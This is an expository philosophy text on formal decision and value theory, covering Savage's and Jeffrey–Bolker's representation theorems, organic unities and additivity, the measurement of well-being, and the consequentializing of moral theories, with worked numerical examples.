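Savage derives probabilities from preferences between bets. If the vendor would rather stake a prize on fine weather than on a coin landing heads, he takes her to consider fine weather more probable than heads. To turn such comparisons into a number, suppose that she is equally willing to bet on any of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten coin tosses. If she would rather bet on fine weather than on any 307 of these sequences, but would rather bet on any 308 of them than on fine weather, her probability of fine weather is between 307/1,024 and 308/1,024, or about 0.30. Using more tosses narrows the range.

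Once the states have probabilities, each act amounts to a lottery, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives the utilities. Savage showed that one act is at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high, where the expected utility of an act *f* is ∑ *P*(*s*) · *u*(*f*(*s*)). The probability function is unique, and the utilities form an interval scale.

### Acts nobody could perform

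Savage's agent has to rank every function from states to outcomes. Schmeidler and Wakker count these functions for an agent with three available acts, each with two possible outcomes, and four different outcomes in all. The three acts can turn out in 2 · 2 · 2 = 8 ways, so there are eight states and 4⁸ = 65,536 functions. To choose among three acts, the agent would have to rank 65,533 others that she can't choose. Schmeidler and Wakker reply that if she is convinced she could rank them all in line with the axioms, she can skip the ranking and estimate probabilities and utilities directly.

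This is a reasonable reply when the extra acts are unavailable, but some of them are contradictory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone buying lemonade for the weekend, who will enjoy it more if the weather is hot. State neutrality requires us to include the weather in the outcome, as in "I drink lemonade in hot weather". But Savage's domain contains an act that yields this outcome in every state, including the cold ones. The more fully we describe the outcomes, the more such acts there are.

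The sure-thing principle also makes sense only if the agent's acts don't affect the probabilities of the states. Suppose a smoker divides the future into states in which she lives to 80 and states in which she dies at 60. She enjoys smoking whichever happens, so by the businessman's reasoning she should carry on, even though smoking makes an early death more likely. She could use different states, such as the ways her body might react to smoking. But to choose them, we must already know which states she thinks her acts can't influence, whereas the theorem was supposed to derive her beliefs from her preferences.

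### The same prize in different states

A further assumption affects the numbers themselves. Suppose the vendor is indifferent between a bet that pays $50 in fine weather and one that pays $50 in rain. Savage concludes that she thinks both equally likely. She might instead think rain twice as likely but get twice as much out of $50 when the sun is shining. If $0 is worth 0 in any weather, the two explanations give the bets the same values:

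| | Equally likely | Rain twice as likely |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of fine weather | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Probability of rain | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Value of $50 in fine weather | 1 | 3/2 |
| Value of $50 in rain | 1 | 3/4 |
| Bet on fine weather | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Bet on rain | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, gives a one-line proof that this works for every act. Take any other probability function *Q* that gives no state a probability of zero. Then

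*P*(*s*) · *u*(*x*) = *Q*(*s*) · [*P*(*s*)/*Q*(*s*) · *u*(*x*)],

so we can replace *P* with *Q* if we multiply the values in each state by *P*(*s*)/*Q*(*s*). Every act keeps its expected utility. State neutrality doesn't exclude this, because multiplying all the values in a state by a positive number doesn't change how the outcomes rank there. Savage's probabilities are therefore unique only if we assume that an outcome has the same *value* in every state, and no choice between acts can test that assumption. Bjorndahl and Halpern's theory of described acts left beliefs open in the same way.

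The assumption that a prize is worth the same in every state is sometimes false. Schmeidler and Wakker mention that income may matter more or less to a family depending on whether its head is alive. The assumption is easy to believe for Ramsey's coin, since few people care how a coin lands. But Baccelli points out that calling the coin neutral already assumes that prizes are worth the same on heads as on tails, so Ramsey's method doesn't avoid the problem.

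We can still learn something about value from the vendor's choices, because within each kind of weather the ratios of differences in value are the same in both columns of the table. But we can't tell from her choices whether $50 is worth more to her in fine weather than in rain.

For further evidence, some decision theorists would simply ask people what they believe. Others hold that choices can reveal beliefs only when the agent can influence which state comes about. This view led the economist Jacques Drèze to the odd conclusion that a probability is precisely defined only when the agent chooses it. Baccelli argues that such influence isn't necessary, and that the problem is less severe for theories other than expected utility.

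### Jeffrey's averaging rule

In 1965 Richard Jeffrey proposed a theory that doesn't separate acts, states and outcomes. Everything that gets a probability or a value is a proposition, including "I go for a swim" and "it rains". "I win $50 and it rains" is a different proposition from "I win $50 and the weather is fine", so the two can have different values.

Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, explains the idea with one of Savage's own examples of an outcome, a refreshing swim with friends. The swimmer may or may not get cramp, and if she does, she may or may not drown. How good the swim is depends on how likely these things are, so it isn't a final outcome with a value of its own. In Jeffrey's theory the same holds for every proposition. Its value is the average value of the ways it could be true, weighted by how probable each would be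 if it were true. For incompatible *X* and *Y*,

*U*(*X* or *Y*) = [*P*(*X*)*U*(*X*) + *P*(*Y*)*U*(*Y*)] / [*P*(*X*) + *P*(*Y*)].

Suppose a dry picnic has a probability of 0.3 and a value of 10, and a wet picnic has a probability of 0.2 and a value of −5. Then "picnic" is worth

[0.3 · 10 + 0.2 · (−5)] / [0.3 + 0.2] = 2/0.5 = 4.

The remaining 0.5 is the probability of having no picnic, and the calculation doesn't use it. Dividing 0.3 and 0.2 by their sum, 0.5, gives 0.6 and 0.4, the probabilities of dry and wet weather if there is a picnic. Someone deciding whether to have a picnic therefore doesn't need to know how likely she is to have one.

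Describing the possibilities in more detail doesn't change the result. If the dry picnic might come with strawberries (probability 0.1, value 16) or without them (probability 0.2, value 7), its value is (1.6 + 1.4)/0.3 = 10, as before. New information can change the value of a proposition, however. If the forecast worsens, so that a dry picnic has a probability of 0.1 and a wet one 0.4, the value of "picnic" falls to −2, although the values of a dry picnic and a wet one haven't changed.

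### Bolker's axioms

The mathematician Ethan Bolker worked out when a ranking of propositions has numbers that obey this rule. His domain contains the negation of each proposition in it and every "or" combination, but leaves out the impossible proposition. It is also *atomless*, which means that every proposition divides into more specific ones, for example according to how a coin would land. This keeps single possible worlds out of the domain. The ranking must be complete, transitive and continuous, and it must meet two more conditions:

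- *Averaging.* If *X* and *Y* are incompatible and *X* is better, then "*X* or *Y*" is worse than *X* and better than *Y*. If they are equally good, "*X* or *Y*" is as good as each.
- *Impartiality.* Suppose *X* and *Y* are incompatible and equally good, and adding "or *Z*" to each gives two equally good propositions, where *Z* is incompatible with both and not as good as they are or better than they are. Then adding any other proposition incompatible with both also gives equally good results.

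Averaging is much weaker than independence, because independence concerns mixtures with any probabilities, while the weights in "*X* or *Y*" are fixed by the probabilities of *X* and *Y*. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that averaging doesn't directly conflict with Allais's choices. Averaging does rule out possible propositions with a probability of zero, because combining *X* with one using "or" would leave the value of *X* unchanged.

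The impartiality axiom provides a test for whether two propositions are equally probable. Suppose a picnic in the park and a picnic on the beach are each worth 4, and winning a prize is worth 20. If the park and the prize each have a probability of 0.1 and the beach 0.3, then "park or prize" is worth 12 and "beach or prize" only 8, because each value is an average weighted by probability and the beach has more weight than the park. The two are equally good only if the picnics are equally probable, and this should hold for any prize. Jeffrey admitted that the axiom "is there because we need it". Broome agrees that its justification presupposes the averaging it is meant to help prove, but thinks Savage's axiom about prizes is no better justified.

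### What remains indeterminate

Bolker proved that a ranking that meets these conditions has a probability function *P* and a value function *U* that obey the averaging rule. They are less unique than Savage's. We can replace them with

*U*′ = (*aU* + *b*)/(*cU* + *d*) and *P*′ = *P* · (*cU* + *d*),

which is a *fractional linear transformation* of *U*. The conditions are that *ad* − *bc* is positive, that *cU* + *d* is positive for every proposition, and that the new probabilities still add up to 1. If *c* = 0, then *d* = 1, the probabilities stay the same and *U* changes only as on an interval scale. Any other *c* changes both functions.

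To see how much this leaves open, suppose having no picnic is worth −4 and no proposition is worth −10 or less. We can then choose *a* = 1, *b* = 0, *c* = 0.1 and *d* = 1:

| | *P* | *U* | *P*′ | *U*′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry picnic | 0.3 | 10 | 0.6 | 5 |
| Picnic | 0.5 | 4 | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| No picnic | 0.5 | −4 | 0.3 | −6.7 |
| Wet picnic | 0.2 | −5 | 0.1 | −10 |

The new numbers give the same ranking and obey the averaging rule. The transformation leaves each product of probability and value unchanged (for the dry picnic, 0.3 · 10 = 0.6 · 5), so a change in one offsets a change in the other, much as in the vendor's case. But having no picnic is more probable than having a dry one under *P* and less probable under *P*′. The relative sizes of the gaps between values change too. A proposition that is certain to be true is worth 0 on both scales. The dry picnic is twice as far above 0 as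 the wet one is below it on the old scale, but only half as far on the new one. The ranking therefore determines neither which of two propositions is more probable nor the ratios of differences in value.

The one exception is when values have neither an upper nor a lower limit. Then *cU* + *d* would be negative somewhere unless *c* = 0, so the probabilities are unique and the values form an interval scale. Broome points out that nobody has given an intuitive account of what such preferences would be like.

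Bolker and Jeffrey attribute the looser result to the smaller range of preferences they use. Savage's agent has to rank imaginary arrangements, such as a coin toss determining tomorrow's weather, and these rankings help separate belief from value. Jeffrey thought the main advantage of his theory was that the agent can keep her actual beliefs about what causes what.

The philosopher James Joyce removes the indeterminacy by adding a second ranking, which orders propositions by how probable the agent thinks they are. If she thinks having no picnic is more probable than having a dry one, for example, that rules out *P*′. Given suitable axioms for this ranking, together with Bolker's axioms, the probabilities are unique and the values form an interval scale. Joyce doesn't think preferences alone should be enough to determine beliefs. The vendor's case supports him, since Savage gets a unique answer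 there only by assuming something about value that her choices can't confirm. Bradley gets the same uniqueness by adding conditionals such as "if it rains, we go to the museum" to the domain, which brings back something like Ramsey's prospects.

| | Savage | Jeffrey and Bolker |
|---|---|---|
| Items ranked | all functions from states to outcomes | propositions, including acts |
| Impossible items | included | excluded |
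| Value of an outcome | the same in every state | may depend on the state |
| Acts that affect the probability of states | not allowed | allowed |
| Probabilities | unique, given the same value in every state | usually not unique |
| Values | interval scale | usually unique only up to fractional linear transformations |

In *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, Herrmann, Mohseni and ben_levinstein (2025) argue that an agent's domain should include every proposition she can entertain, even those about herself, and exclude events she considers impossible. Savage's theory has trouble meeting either requirement.

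### Good news and good choices

Jeffrey's theory has its own well-known difficulty. In an example Broome takes from the philosopher David Lewis, a woman and her twin each choose whether to act nicely or nastily. If both are nice, each gets 5, and if both are nasty, each gets 1. If only one is nasty, she gets 7 and the other gets 0. They can't influence each other, but they think alike. If the woman is 90% sure that her twin will do whatever she does, Jeffrey's theory values being nice at 0.9 · 5 + 0.1 · 0 = 4.5 and being nasty at 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · 7 = 1.6. Yet she gets more by being nasty whatever her twin does, so most people think that a self-interested person should be nasty.

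Her being nice is evidence that her twin will be nice, but doesn't cause it. Broome concedes that this is a weakness if the numbers are supposed to guide her choice, but he sees no problem if they measure how good it would be for a proposition to be true. If she learned that she was going to be nice, she would be right to be pleased, because she could then expect to get 5. This is a sensible way to understand the value of propositions, since nobody can choose to make most of them true. But it means that "I am nice" can have a higher value than "I am nasty" even when being nasty is the better choice.

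## Assigning value to patterns and wholes

Jeffrey's averaging rule gives the value of "*X* or *Y*", but no similar rule gives the value of "*X* and *Y*". We may know how good it is that someone is virtuous and how good it is that she is happy, and still not know how good it is that she is both. The same problem arises for a life, which has many years, and for a society, which has many people. The simplest solution would be to give each part a number and add the numbers.

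Kant's view of happiness is a well-known obstacle. Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, discusses a version from the philosopher Graham Oddie, in which happiness makes things better if the happy person is virtuous and worse if she is vicious. The four combinations might have these values:

| | Happy | Unhappy |
|---|---|---|
| Virtuous | 10 | 4 |
| Vicious | −6 | −2 |

The values in this table can't be produced by adding separate numbers for virtue, vice, happiness and unhappiness. If they could, a change from unhappy to happy would make the same difference in both rows, but it adds 6 in the top row and subtracts 4 in the bottom one.

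We can correct the sum by adding an *interaction term*, a number for a combination of features on top of the numbers for each feature alone. We start from a baseline of −2, add 6 if the person is virtuous, subtract 4 if she is happy, and add another 10 if she is both. A virtuous, happy person then gets −2 + 6 − 4 + 10 = 10, and the other three combinations also get the correct values.

The −4 is the effect of happiness on the vicious, unhappy person we started from, so it doesn't mean that happiness is bad in itself. If we start from the virtuous, unhappy person instead, the baseline is 4, vice gets −6, happiness gets +6, and the two together get a further −10. The table is the same, but happiness now has a positive number.

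G. E. Moore called a whole an *organic unity* if its value differs from the sum of the values of its parts. The encyclopedia entry *Organic Unities* describes his main examples. Moore thought that a beautiful object nobody sees has little value, and so does merely being conscious, but that being conscious of a beautiful object is very good. Malicious pleasure is another example. If pleasure always added value, enjoying another person's suffering would make the situation better.

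Whether there is an interaction can depend on the scale. Suppose having no cutlery is worth 1, a knife or a fork alone 2, and both together 4. Adding the separate gains from the knife and the fork to the starting value gives only 3, so we need an interaction term of 1. But if only the order of the numbers matters, we can replace them with 0, 1 and 2, and the interaction disappears. We can't remove the interaction in Kant's view this way, because happiness raises the value in one row and lowers it in the other.

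### Writing down many interactions

Ten yes/no features have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and in general each needs its own number. Interaction terms can reproduce any such assignment. We write the value of a set of features *S* as

*u*(*S*) = ∑ *m*(*T*),

where the sum runs over every set *T* contained in *S*, including the empty set and *S* itself. To find the terms, we start with the baseline and work up to larger sets. Each new term is whatever remains after we subtract the smaller ones, so the term for virtue and happiness is 10 − (−2 + 6 − 4) = 10.

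If the value of a combination of ten features is written as a sum with one term for each subset of the features, there are 1,024 terms, so this saves nothing over listing every combination's value unless many terms are zero. *Expressive Power of Weighted Propositional Formulas for Cardinal Preference Modelling* (Chevaleyre, Endriss and Lang, 2006) calls a function *k-additive* if it needs no terms for sets of more than *k* features. Ten features need 56 numbers if they interact only in pairs (one baseline, 10 single terms and 45 pair terms), and 11 if they don't interact at all.

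We can also keep a few large interactions and drop the rest. *Robust Ordinal Regression for Subsets Comparisons with Interactions* (2023) gives an example with four items worth 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a penalty of 10 for having the first three together. Five numbers describe this function, whereas a model with a term for every group of one to three items would need 14.

Logical formulas are a convenient way to write such functions down. We give each formula a weight, and the value of a situation is the total weight of the formulas that are true in it. Kant's view then becomes a list of four:

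- "true", which holds in every situation: −2
- "virtuous": 6
- "happy": −4
- "virtuous and happy": 10

*Representing Utility Functions via Weighted Goals* (Uckelman, Chevaleyre and colleagues, 2009) proves that each function has only one set of weights if the formulas may combine features only with "and". If we also allow "not" and "or", several lists of weighted formulas can describe the same function, and some can be much shorter than the list that uses only "and". For example, suppose a situation is worth 1 if it has at least one of ten features and 0 otherwise. We can describe this with a single formula if we use "or", but with "and" alone we need 1,023 formulas, one for each non-empty set of features, with weight +1 for sets of odd size and −1 for sets of even size.

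Finding the best combination can be hard even when the description is short. Without interactions, we include every feature with a positive weight. Uckelman and colleagues show that once pairs can interact, deciding whether any combination reaches a given value is NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check.

### When a plain sum is enough

If the numbers come from lotteries, there is an exact test for whether a sum will do. *Problem-Focused Incremental Elicitation of Multi-Attribute Utility Models* (2013) states it as a well-known condition: the ranking of lotteries must depend only on the probabilities of each feature taken separately. Consider two lotteries about a person's character and happiness:

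- The first gives even chances of "virtuous and happy" and "vicious and unhappy". It is worth (10 − 2)/2 = 4.
- The second gives even chances of "virtuous and unhappy" and "vicious and happy". It is worth (4 − 6)/2 = −1.

Both lotteries give a 1/2 chance of virtue and a 1/2 chance of happiness, so adding separate values for virtue and happiness would always rank them equally. Someone who accepts Kant's view prefers the first because it gives happiness only to the virtuous.

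We can also test for additivity without lotteries. A ranking is *separable* if the features that two items share, however many there are, never affect which item is better. Debreu proved in 1960 that a separable ranking can be represented by a sum of numbers, one for each feature, if the ranking is complete, transitive and continuous, and at least three features matter, each of which varies continuously. We can then choose any unit for the numbers, as long as it is the same for every feature, and any zero for each feature.

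The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* introduces the subject with someone comparing flats by size, location and rent. Suppose she is indifferent between 40 square metres at £600 a month and 50 at £700, and also between 50 at £600 and 62 at £700. The steps from 40 to 50 and from 50 to 62 each make up for the same rise in rent, so they are equally valuable to her. Finding more such steps lets us build a scale for the value of size, much as we counted equal steps between cities. The method requires separability, which here means that her answers must be the same for a central flat as for one in the suburbs.

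Separability isn't always enough for yes/no features, which don't vary continuously. Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg found a separable ranking of the combinations of five yes/no features that no sum fits. To guarantee a sum, we need a stronger condition on whole lists of comparisons, similar to the cancellation axiom in Bjorndahl and Halpern's theory.

### The shape of a life

Many people think a life that gets better is preferable to one that gets worse, even if the days in both are equally good overall. This preference alone doesn't rule out treating a life's value as a sum over its periods, because later periods might count for more. If the second of three periods counts double and the third triple, a life that goes 3, 5, 7 is worth 34 and one that goes 7, 5, 3 is worth 26.

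A sum does become impossible if it is the declines themselves that are bad. Suppose a life is worth the total of its three scores minus the size of every fall from one period to the next:

| First two periods | Third period is 8 | Third period is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4, then 7 | 19 | 8 |
| 7, then 5 | 18 | 9 |

The better start depends on how the life ends. Starting with 4 and 7 is better if the life ends well, because the life then never declines. If it ends badly, it declines whichever way it starts, so the start with the higher total is better. The ranking is therefore not separable, and no sum can represent it, even one that weights periods differently.

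Variety raises a similar problem, since a year of painting may add more after a year of music than after another year of painting. The philosopher Fred Feldman suggests that patterns such as variety matter only because of their effects. Monotony, for example, causes boredom, which a proper score for each day would already include. This plausibly explains the value of variety, but it is less convincing for a decline that the person never notices, such as the gradual loss of her reputation.

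In *Population, separability, and discounting*, Broome gives a different objection to judging each time separately. He compares two populations with the same quality of life. Everyone lives for two years in one and four years in the other, and births are spaced so that exactly two people are alive at every time in both. Each moment then looks the same in the two populations, so adding up the moments can't favour the longer lives, and we have to look at whole lives to see the difference.

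### Equality between people

Whole lives may not be separable either. Suppose we can compare well-being between people, and a society's value is its total well-being minus the gap between its best-off and worst-off members. Its members are Ann, Bob and Cat. The first option gives Ann and Bob 4 each, and the second gives Ann 3 and Bob 7. If Cat has 4, the first option has value 12 − 0 = 12 and the second 14 − 4 = 10. If Cat has 10, the first has value 18 − 6 = 12 and the second 20 − 7 = 13. Which option is better for the society therefore depends on Cat's well-being, though neither option changes it.

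Separability conflicts with the view that inequality is bad in itself, but not with giving priority to the worse-off. For example, we might add up the square roots of people's well-being, so that raising someone from 1 to 4 counts as much as raising someone from 4 to 9. This favours the worse-off, but each person's contribution to the total still doesn't depend on how everyone else is doing.

*Separability of Lives* defends separability between people, for a fixed population, on the basis of the *principle of personal good*, roughly the principle that an outcome is better if it is better for somebody and worse for nobody. Broome has tried to reconcile this principle with a concern for equality by treating unfairness as a harm to the person who suffers it. Ann's share of the harm then lowers her own number, so we can add people's numbers again, but we can no longer work out Ann's number without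 looking at Bob and Cat.

### Counting the pattern as a part

The same idea can help with organic unities in general. If a pattern is good or bad, we can count it as a further part. Moore did something like this when he held that a thing's value "on the whole" is the sum of the values of its parts plus a value it has "as a whole".

To avoid counting anything twice, we need a rule about which parts to include. Nebel's *The Sum of Well-Being* (2023) considers the proposition that you are happy and there are at least seven giraffes. This may be good for you, but only because it entails that you are happy. To handle cases like this, Gilbert Harman argued in 1967 that the theory of intrinsic value needs a notion of *basic* intrinsic value, which Perrine uses to avoid counting A three times. Sven Danielsson and Erik Carlson later used this notion to explain Moore's value "as a whole". On their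 approach, a happy childhood followed by a sad adulthood may involve three basic states: the happy childhood, the sad adulthood and the fact that the life goes downhill.

For Kant's view, the extra state might be that the person gets what she deserves, meaning that she is happy if virtuous and unhappy if vicious. Each value in the table is then the sum of a baseline of −7 and, where each is present, 11 for virtue, 1 for happiness and 5 for desert. Happiness has a small positive value wherever it occurs, and a vicious person's unhappiness is better than her happiness because she deserves it.

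One could also say that happiness is worth 6 in a virtuous person and −4 in a vicious one. This gives the same totals without a term for the combination. Moore couldn't accept it, because he thought that a thing's intrinsic value depends only on its intrinsic properties, and a vicious person's happiness might feel exactly like a virtuous person's. Another option, which *Organic Unities* attributes to Michael Zimmerman, is to deny that "someone is pleased" has any value until we specify what she is pleased about. Malicious pleasure is then bad and has no good part.

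Feldman holds that the value of a world is the sum of the values of all the basic states in it. Oliveira (2016), in *Rossian Totalism About Intrinsic Value*, objects that this favours huge populations with poor lives. For example, 10 million wonderful lives worth 100 each total 1 billion, while 300 million lives barely worth living, at 5 each, total 1.5 billion. Adding terms for organic unities within each life doesn't help, because they only change the numbers that go into the total. Oliveira responds that basic states contribute their value to the world only in some circumstances. Others accept that the larger population is better.

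### Does additivity rule anything out?

Four sets of numbers reproduce Kant's table, which suggests that adding may be less restrictive than it seems. Brown argues that it rules out almost nothing for propositions.

Brown begins with a mistaken definition of additivity, on which the value of "*X* and *Y*" is always the value of *X* plus the value of *Y*. If *Y* is *X*, then "*X* and *Y*" is just *X*, so *v*(*X*) = 2*v*(*X*) and every proposition has a value of 0. The definition is mistaken because it adds the values of parts that overlap. He treats one proposition as part of another if the second entails the first, so "virtuous" and "happy" overlap because both entail "virtuous or happy".

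To avoid the overlap, he requires instead that

*v*(*X* and *Y*) = *v*(*X*) + *v*(not-*X* or *Y*).

Adding the proposition "not-*X* or *Y*" to *X* gives "*X* and *Y*", without repeating anything that *X* already contains. The smallest parts of a proposition are then denials of single combinations. For example, "virtuous and happy" has three such parts, because it rules out the other three combinations of virtue and happiness.

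Brown shows that we can always choose values for these parts that add up correctly. With *n* combinations, the denial of a combination gets the sum of all the combinations' values divided by *n* − 1, minus the value of the combination it denies. In Kant's case, the values sum to 6, and 6 divided by 3 is 2:

| Combination | Value | Value of its denial |
|---|---|---|
| Virtuous and happy | 10 | −8 |
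| Virtuous and unhappy | 4 | −2 |
| Vicious and happy | −6 | 8 |
| Vicious and unhappy | −2 | 4 |

A virtuous, happy person gets −2 + 8 + 4 = 10, and a vicious, happy one gets −8 − 2 + 4 = −6. The same method works for any values.

This looks circular, since we worked out the values of the parts from the values they were supposed to explain. Brown accepts that the values of such parts don't explain anything. He argues that additivity alone doesn't conflict with Kant's view, although philosophers often say it does.

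His second argument is that only complete combinations matter in practice. Suppose we can make someone happy but don't know whether she is virtuous. On the numbers above, we gain 6 if she is and lose 4 if she isn't, so we should do it if the probability that she is virtuous is above 40%. We never need the value of "she is happy" by itself, which can't be true on its own because she must also be either virtuous or vicious.

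The argument also weakens a common kind of moral reasoning. James Rachels compared a man who drowns his young cousin with one who watches his cousin drown and does nothing. The second man seems just as bad, so Rachels concluded that the difference between killing and letting die never matters in itself. Shelly Kagan called this kind of inference the *additive fallacy*. A difference may matter in some circumstances and not in others, just as happiness adds value in one row of the table and reduces it in the other.

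Additivity still constrains the values of things whose parts can exist on their own. Brown gives the example of a painting with two contrasting halves. Either half could hang in a gallery by itself, so we can ask how good each one is. But neither half contains the contrast, so their values may not add up to the value of the painting. Additivity is also a constraint when there are fewer part values than wholes. Brown's method succeeds, unsurprisingly, because it uses four numbers to fit four values. A sum for ten separate features has to fit 1,024 values with 11 numbers, which is impossible for most assignments of values.

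Oddie defines additivity in this more demanding way. He requires independent features whose combinations yield all the wholes, but lets us choose the features. "Virtuous" and "gets what she deserves" would make value additive if getting what one deserves added the same amount for everyone. In the table above, it adds 6 for a virtuous person and 4 for a vicious one, so the two features still interact slightly. Brown finds Oddie's definition arbitrary, partly because no independent features could yield exactly five wholes. But predicting the value of new combinations requires a restriction of this kind, since a method that fits every table can't predict any missing entry.

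### What adding requires

Adding up the values of parts without a separate baseline, as Brown does, requires a ratio scale. Such sums mean little if the zero is arbitrary, as with the two holidays in Bangkok. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries don't fix a zero, so it has to be set in another way.

It comes most naturally from an operation that resembles addition. Lengths add up because we can lay two rods end to end, and the result is a rod. Let *a* ○ *b* be the rod we get from *a* and *b*, and let *na* be *n* copies of *a* in a row. *Extensive measurement* is possible exactly when "at least as long as" is complete and transitive and meets three further conditions:

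- *Associativity.* *a* ○ (*b* ○ *c*) ~ (*a* ○ *b*) ○ *c*. It doesn't matter which two rods we join first.
- *Independence.* *a* ≽ *b* exactly when *a* ○ *c* ≽ *b* ○ *c*, and exactly when *c* ○ *a* ≽ *c* ○ *b*. Adding the same rod to both, at either end, never changes which is longer.
- *The Archimedean axiom.* If *a* ≻ *b*, then for any *c* and *d* there is a number *n* such that *na* ○ *c* ≽ *nb* ○ *d*. Enough copies of a small advantage make up for any disadvantage.

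Given these conditions, there is a function *u* that represents the ranking and satisfies

*u*(*a* ○ *b*) = *u*(*a*) + *u*(*b*).

The assignment of numbers is unique up to multiplication by a positive number. We can find the numbers by counting copies. If ten copies of a rod are longer than 73 copies of the unit and shorter than 74, the rod's length is between 7.3 and 7.4 units. Joining also determines the zero, since an item gets 0 exactly when joining it to another makes no difference.

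The operation has to be natural. Otherwise any quantity with enough values would qualify, because we could define *a* ○ *b* as some item whose number equals the sum of the numbers assigned to *a* and *b*.

### Why we can't just choose a zero

On an interval scale of well-being, the choice of zero can change how totals rank populations of different sizes. It doesn't affect the ranking for a fixed population, because moving the zero changes every total by the same amount. But suppose two people could have 5 each, or three people could have 4 each. The larger population has the higher total, 12 against 10. If we move the zero up by 3, the larger population's total becomes 3 and the smaller's becomes 4, so the ranking reverses.

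Nebel compares this with temperature. We can call the freezing point of water zero, but two objects at 2 degrees Celsius still don't have a combined temperature of 4 degrees. Adding the readings only gives the sum of their differences from the freezing point. Similarly, choosing a zero for well-being lets us add differences from that level, but doesn't show that people at that level have no well-being.

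Philosophers and economists have suggested several levels, such as the value of never existing, the value that lives approach as they get shorter, and the value of a life whose addition makes the world neither better nor worse. These may differ. For example, a person might be better off than if she had never existed, even though adding her doesn't improve the world.

### Looking for a way to add well-being

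Nebel therefore looks for an operation on lives that works like joining rods. He first considers joining *segments* of lives. Your well-being plus mine is then the value of one long life in which a part as good as your life is followed by a part as good as mine. A segment has zero value if adding it makes no life better or worse.

Independence then implies that only the value of each segment matters, not how the segments fit together. So it can't matter whether a life declines, has variety or achieves a goal the person has worked towards for years. Independence is stricter than Debreu's separability, because it doesn't allow later periods to count for more. The Archimedean axiom implies that enough barely worthwhile segments would be better than any wonderful life. Some people accept both results, but it would be surprising if we had to accept them just to add up the well-being of different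 people.

Another possibility is to put whole lives *side by side* in a population. We then have to say what grows when we combine two populations:

- If it is how good the population is, the axioms imply that a population with a higher total is always better. People who also care about equality must reject this, although many of them still talk about total well-being.
- If it is how much well-being the population contains, we have almost assumed what we wanted to explain. Nobody thinks that a large enough heap of feathers contains more density than an anvil.
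- If it is how good things are for the people in it, the axioms fail. When everyone in one population is better off than everyone in another, things seem better for the first group however many people the second contains.

A third operation puts whole lives one after another, as if one person lived them all without remembering the earlier ones. The philosopher C. I. Lewis proposed a similar test in 1946. This operation no longer requires adding within a life, but it assumes that one person could live several lives, which some theories of personal identity deny. It also implies that if your life is good, living it again and again would be better and better for you. Finally, it assumes that a life has the same value whatever comes before or after it, which is false if it is bad for you when your descendants ruin your life's work.

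Nebel's last proposal avoids these problems by combining *basic propositions* about what is good for a person. We can join two of them with "and" if this doesn't create a further basic good or bad, such as a life getting worse over time. If it does, we list the new good or bad alongside the original two, and replace everything on the list with equally good propositions that don't interact. To add your well-being to mine, we look for a single person for whom suitable replacements for all our basic goods and bads could be true together.

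This operation allows for organic unities, and independence is plausible because nothing interacts. But it assumes that suitable replacements always exist. If the most important goods in life are themselves patterns, such as how one's projects and relationships fit together, a single person may not be able to have enough of them without new patterns appearing. Nebel concludes that we can't assume that a sum of well-being exists, though he doesn't deny that one does.

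Even without a real zero for well-being, gains and losses can be added on an interval scale if people's units are comparable. A ranking of outcomes may also have the mathematical form of a sum, as in a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, whether or not well-being itself adds up. Problems arise when the number of people varies. Suppose the ranking of populations must stay the same whenever we move the zero or change the unit for everyone. Then, with a few modest assumptions, adding people makes things better exactly when they are better off than the existing average. If everyone is in agony, it would therefore be good to create more people in slightly milder agony. Nebel finds this unacceptable, and it is hard to disagree. Anyone who rejects this conclusion must either find an operation that gives well-being a real zero or let the ranking depend on a level of well-being that the scale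 doesn't single out.

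## Assigning value to actions and histories

If we rank worlds by number, we can give each act the number of the world it would bring about, and call an act right when no available act has a higher number. This is the core of consequentialism. The numbers need only be ordinal if the agent knows what each act would lead to.

Suppose Omar will kill two innocent people unless Nina kills one. If each killing counts as −1, the outcome is worth −1 if she kills and −2 if she refuses, so she should kill. Many people think she shouldn't. On their view, rights limit what Nina herself may do, rather than just giving her the goal of reducing the number of violations.

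### Moving the duty into the outcome

Consequentialists can reply that this ranking leaves something out. To *consequentialize* a theory is to rank outcomes so that the acts it counts as right are exactly those with the best outcomes. *Consequentialize This* (Brown 2011) quotes a recipe from Dreier, which is to find the features of acts that matter in the theory and count them among the consequences. If a theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise becomes a bad result. In Nina's case, we can subtract a further 10 for each killing she commits. Killing then gets −11 and refusing gets −2.

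Under these numbers, she may still kill one person to prevent twelve killings, because −12 is lower than −11. A theory that never allows this, however many lives are at stake, needs a lexicographic ranking, which compares options first by how many people she kills and uses killings by others only to break ties.

The new function is Nina's. Omar's function subtracts the extra 10 for killings that he commits, so the two functions give the same world different numbers. Philosophers call this kind of value *agent-relative*.

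Some views need more than that. Suppose Nina knows that unless she kills one person today, she will herself kill two next week. Subtracting 10 for every killing she commits gives −11 for killing today and −22 for refusing, so she should kill. Anyone who thinks this is still wrong needs a *time-relative* function too, which subtracts the 10 only for killings she commits now:

| | Nina kills one now | Omar kills two | Nina kills two later |
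|---|---|---|---|
| −1 for every killing | −1 | −2 | −2 |
| a further −10 if Nina does it | −11 | −2 | −22 |
| a further −10 only if Nina does it now | −11 | −2 | −2 |

Next week, the extra 10 will apply to that week's killings. Nina will then assign different numbers to the same worlds, although she has learned nothing and still holds the same moral view.

The numbers reproduce a theory's verdicts, but not necessarily its reasons. Someone can think killing is wrong because it violates a right, and not because it makes the world worse. Brown sets this worry aside by defining consequentialism purely by its verdicts about which acts are right. This makes consequentializing as easy as possible.

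### Theories that resist

Even on this generous definition, some theories resist. In Brown's model, a theory tells each agent which worlds she may choose from any finite set. He proves that the permissible worlds are always the best ones on some complete and transitive ranking exactly when the theory meets three conditions:

- *Agent neutrality.* Everyone may choose the same worlds from the same set.
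- *No moral dilemmas.* Every set contains at least one permissible world.
- *Dominance.* If one world is permissible and another wrong in some choice, the other is wrong in every choice that includes both.

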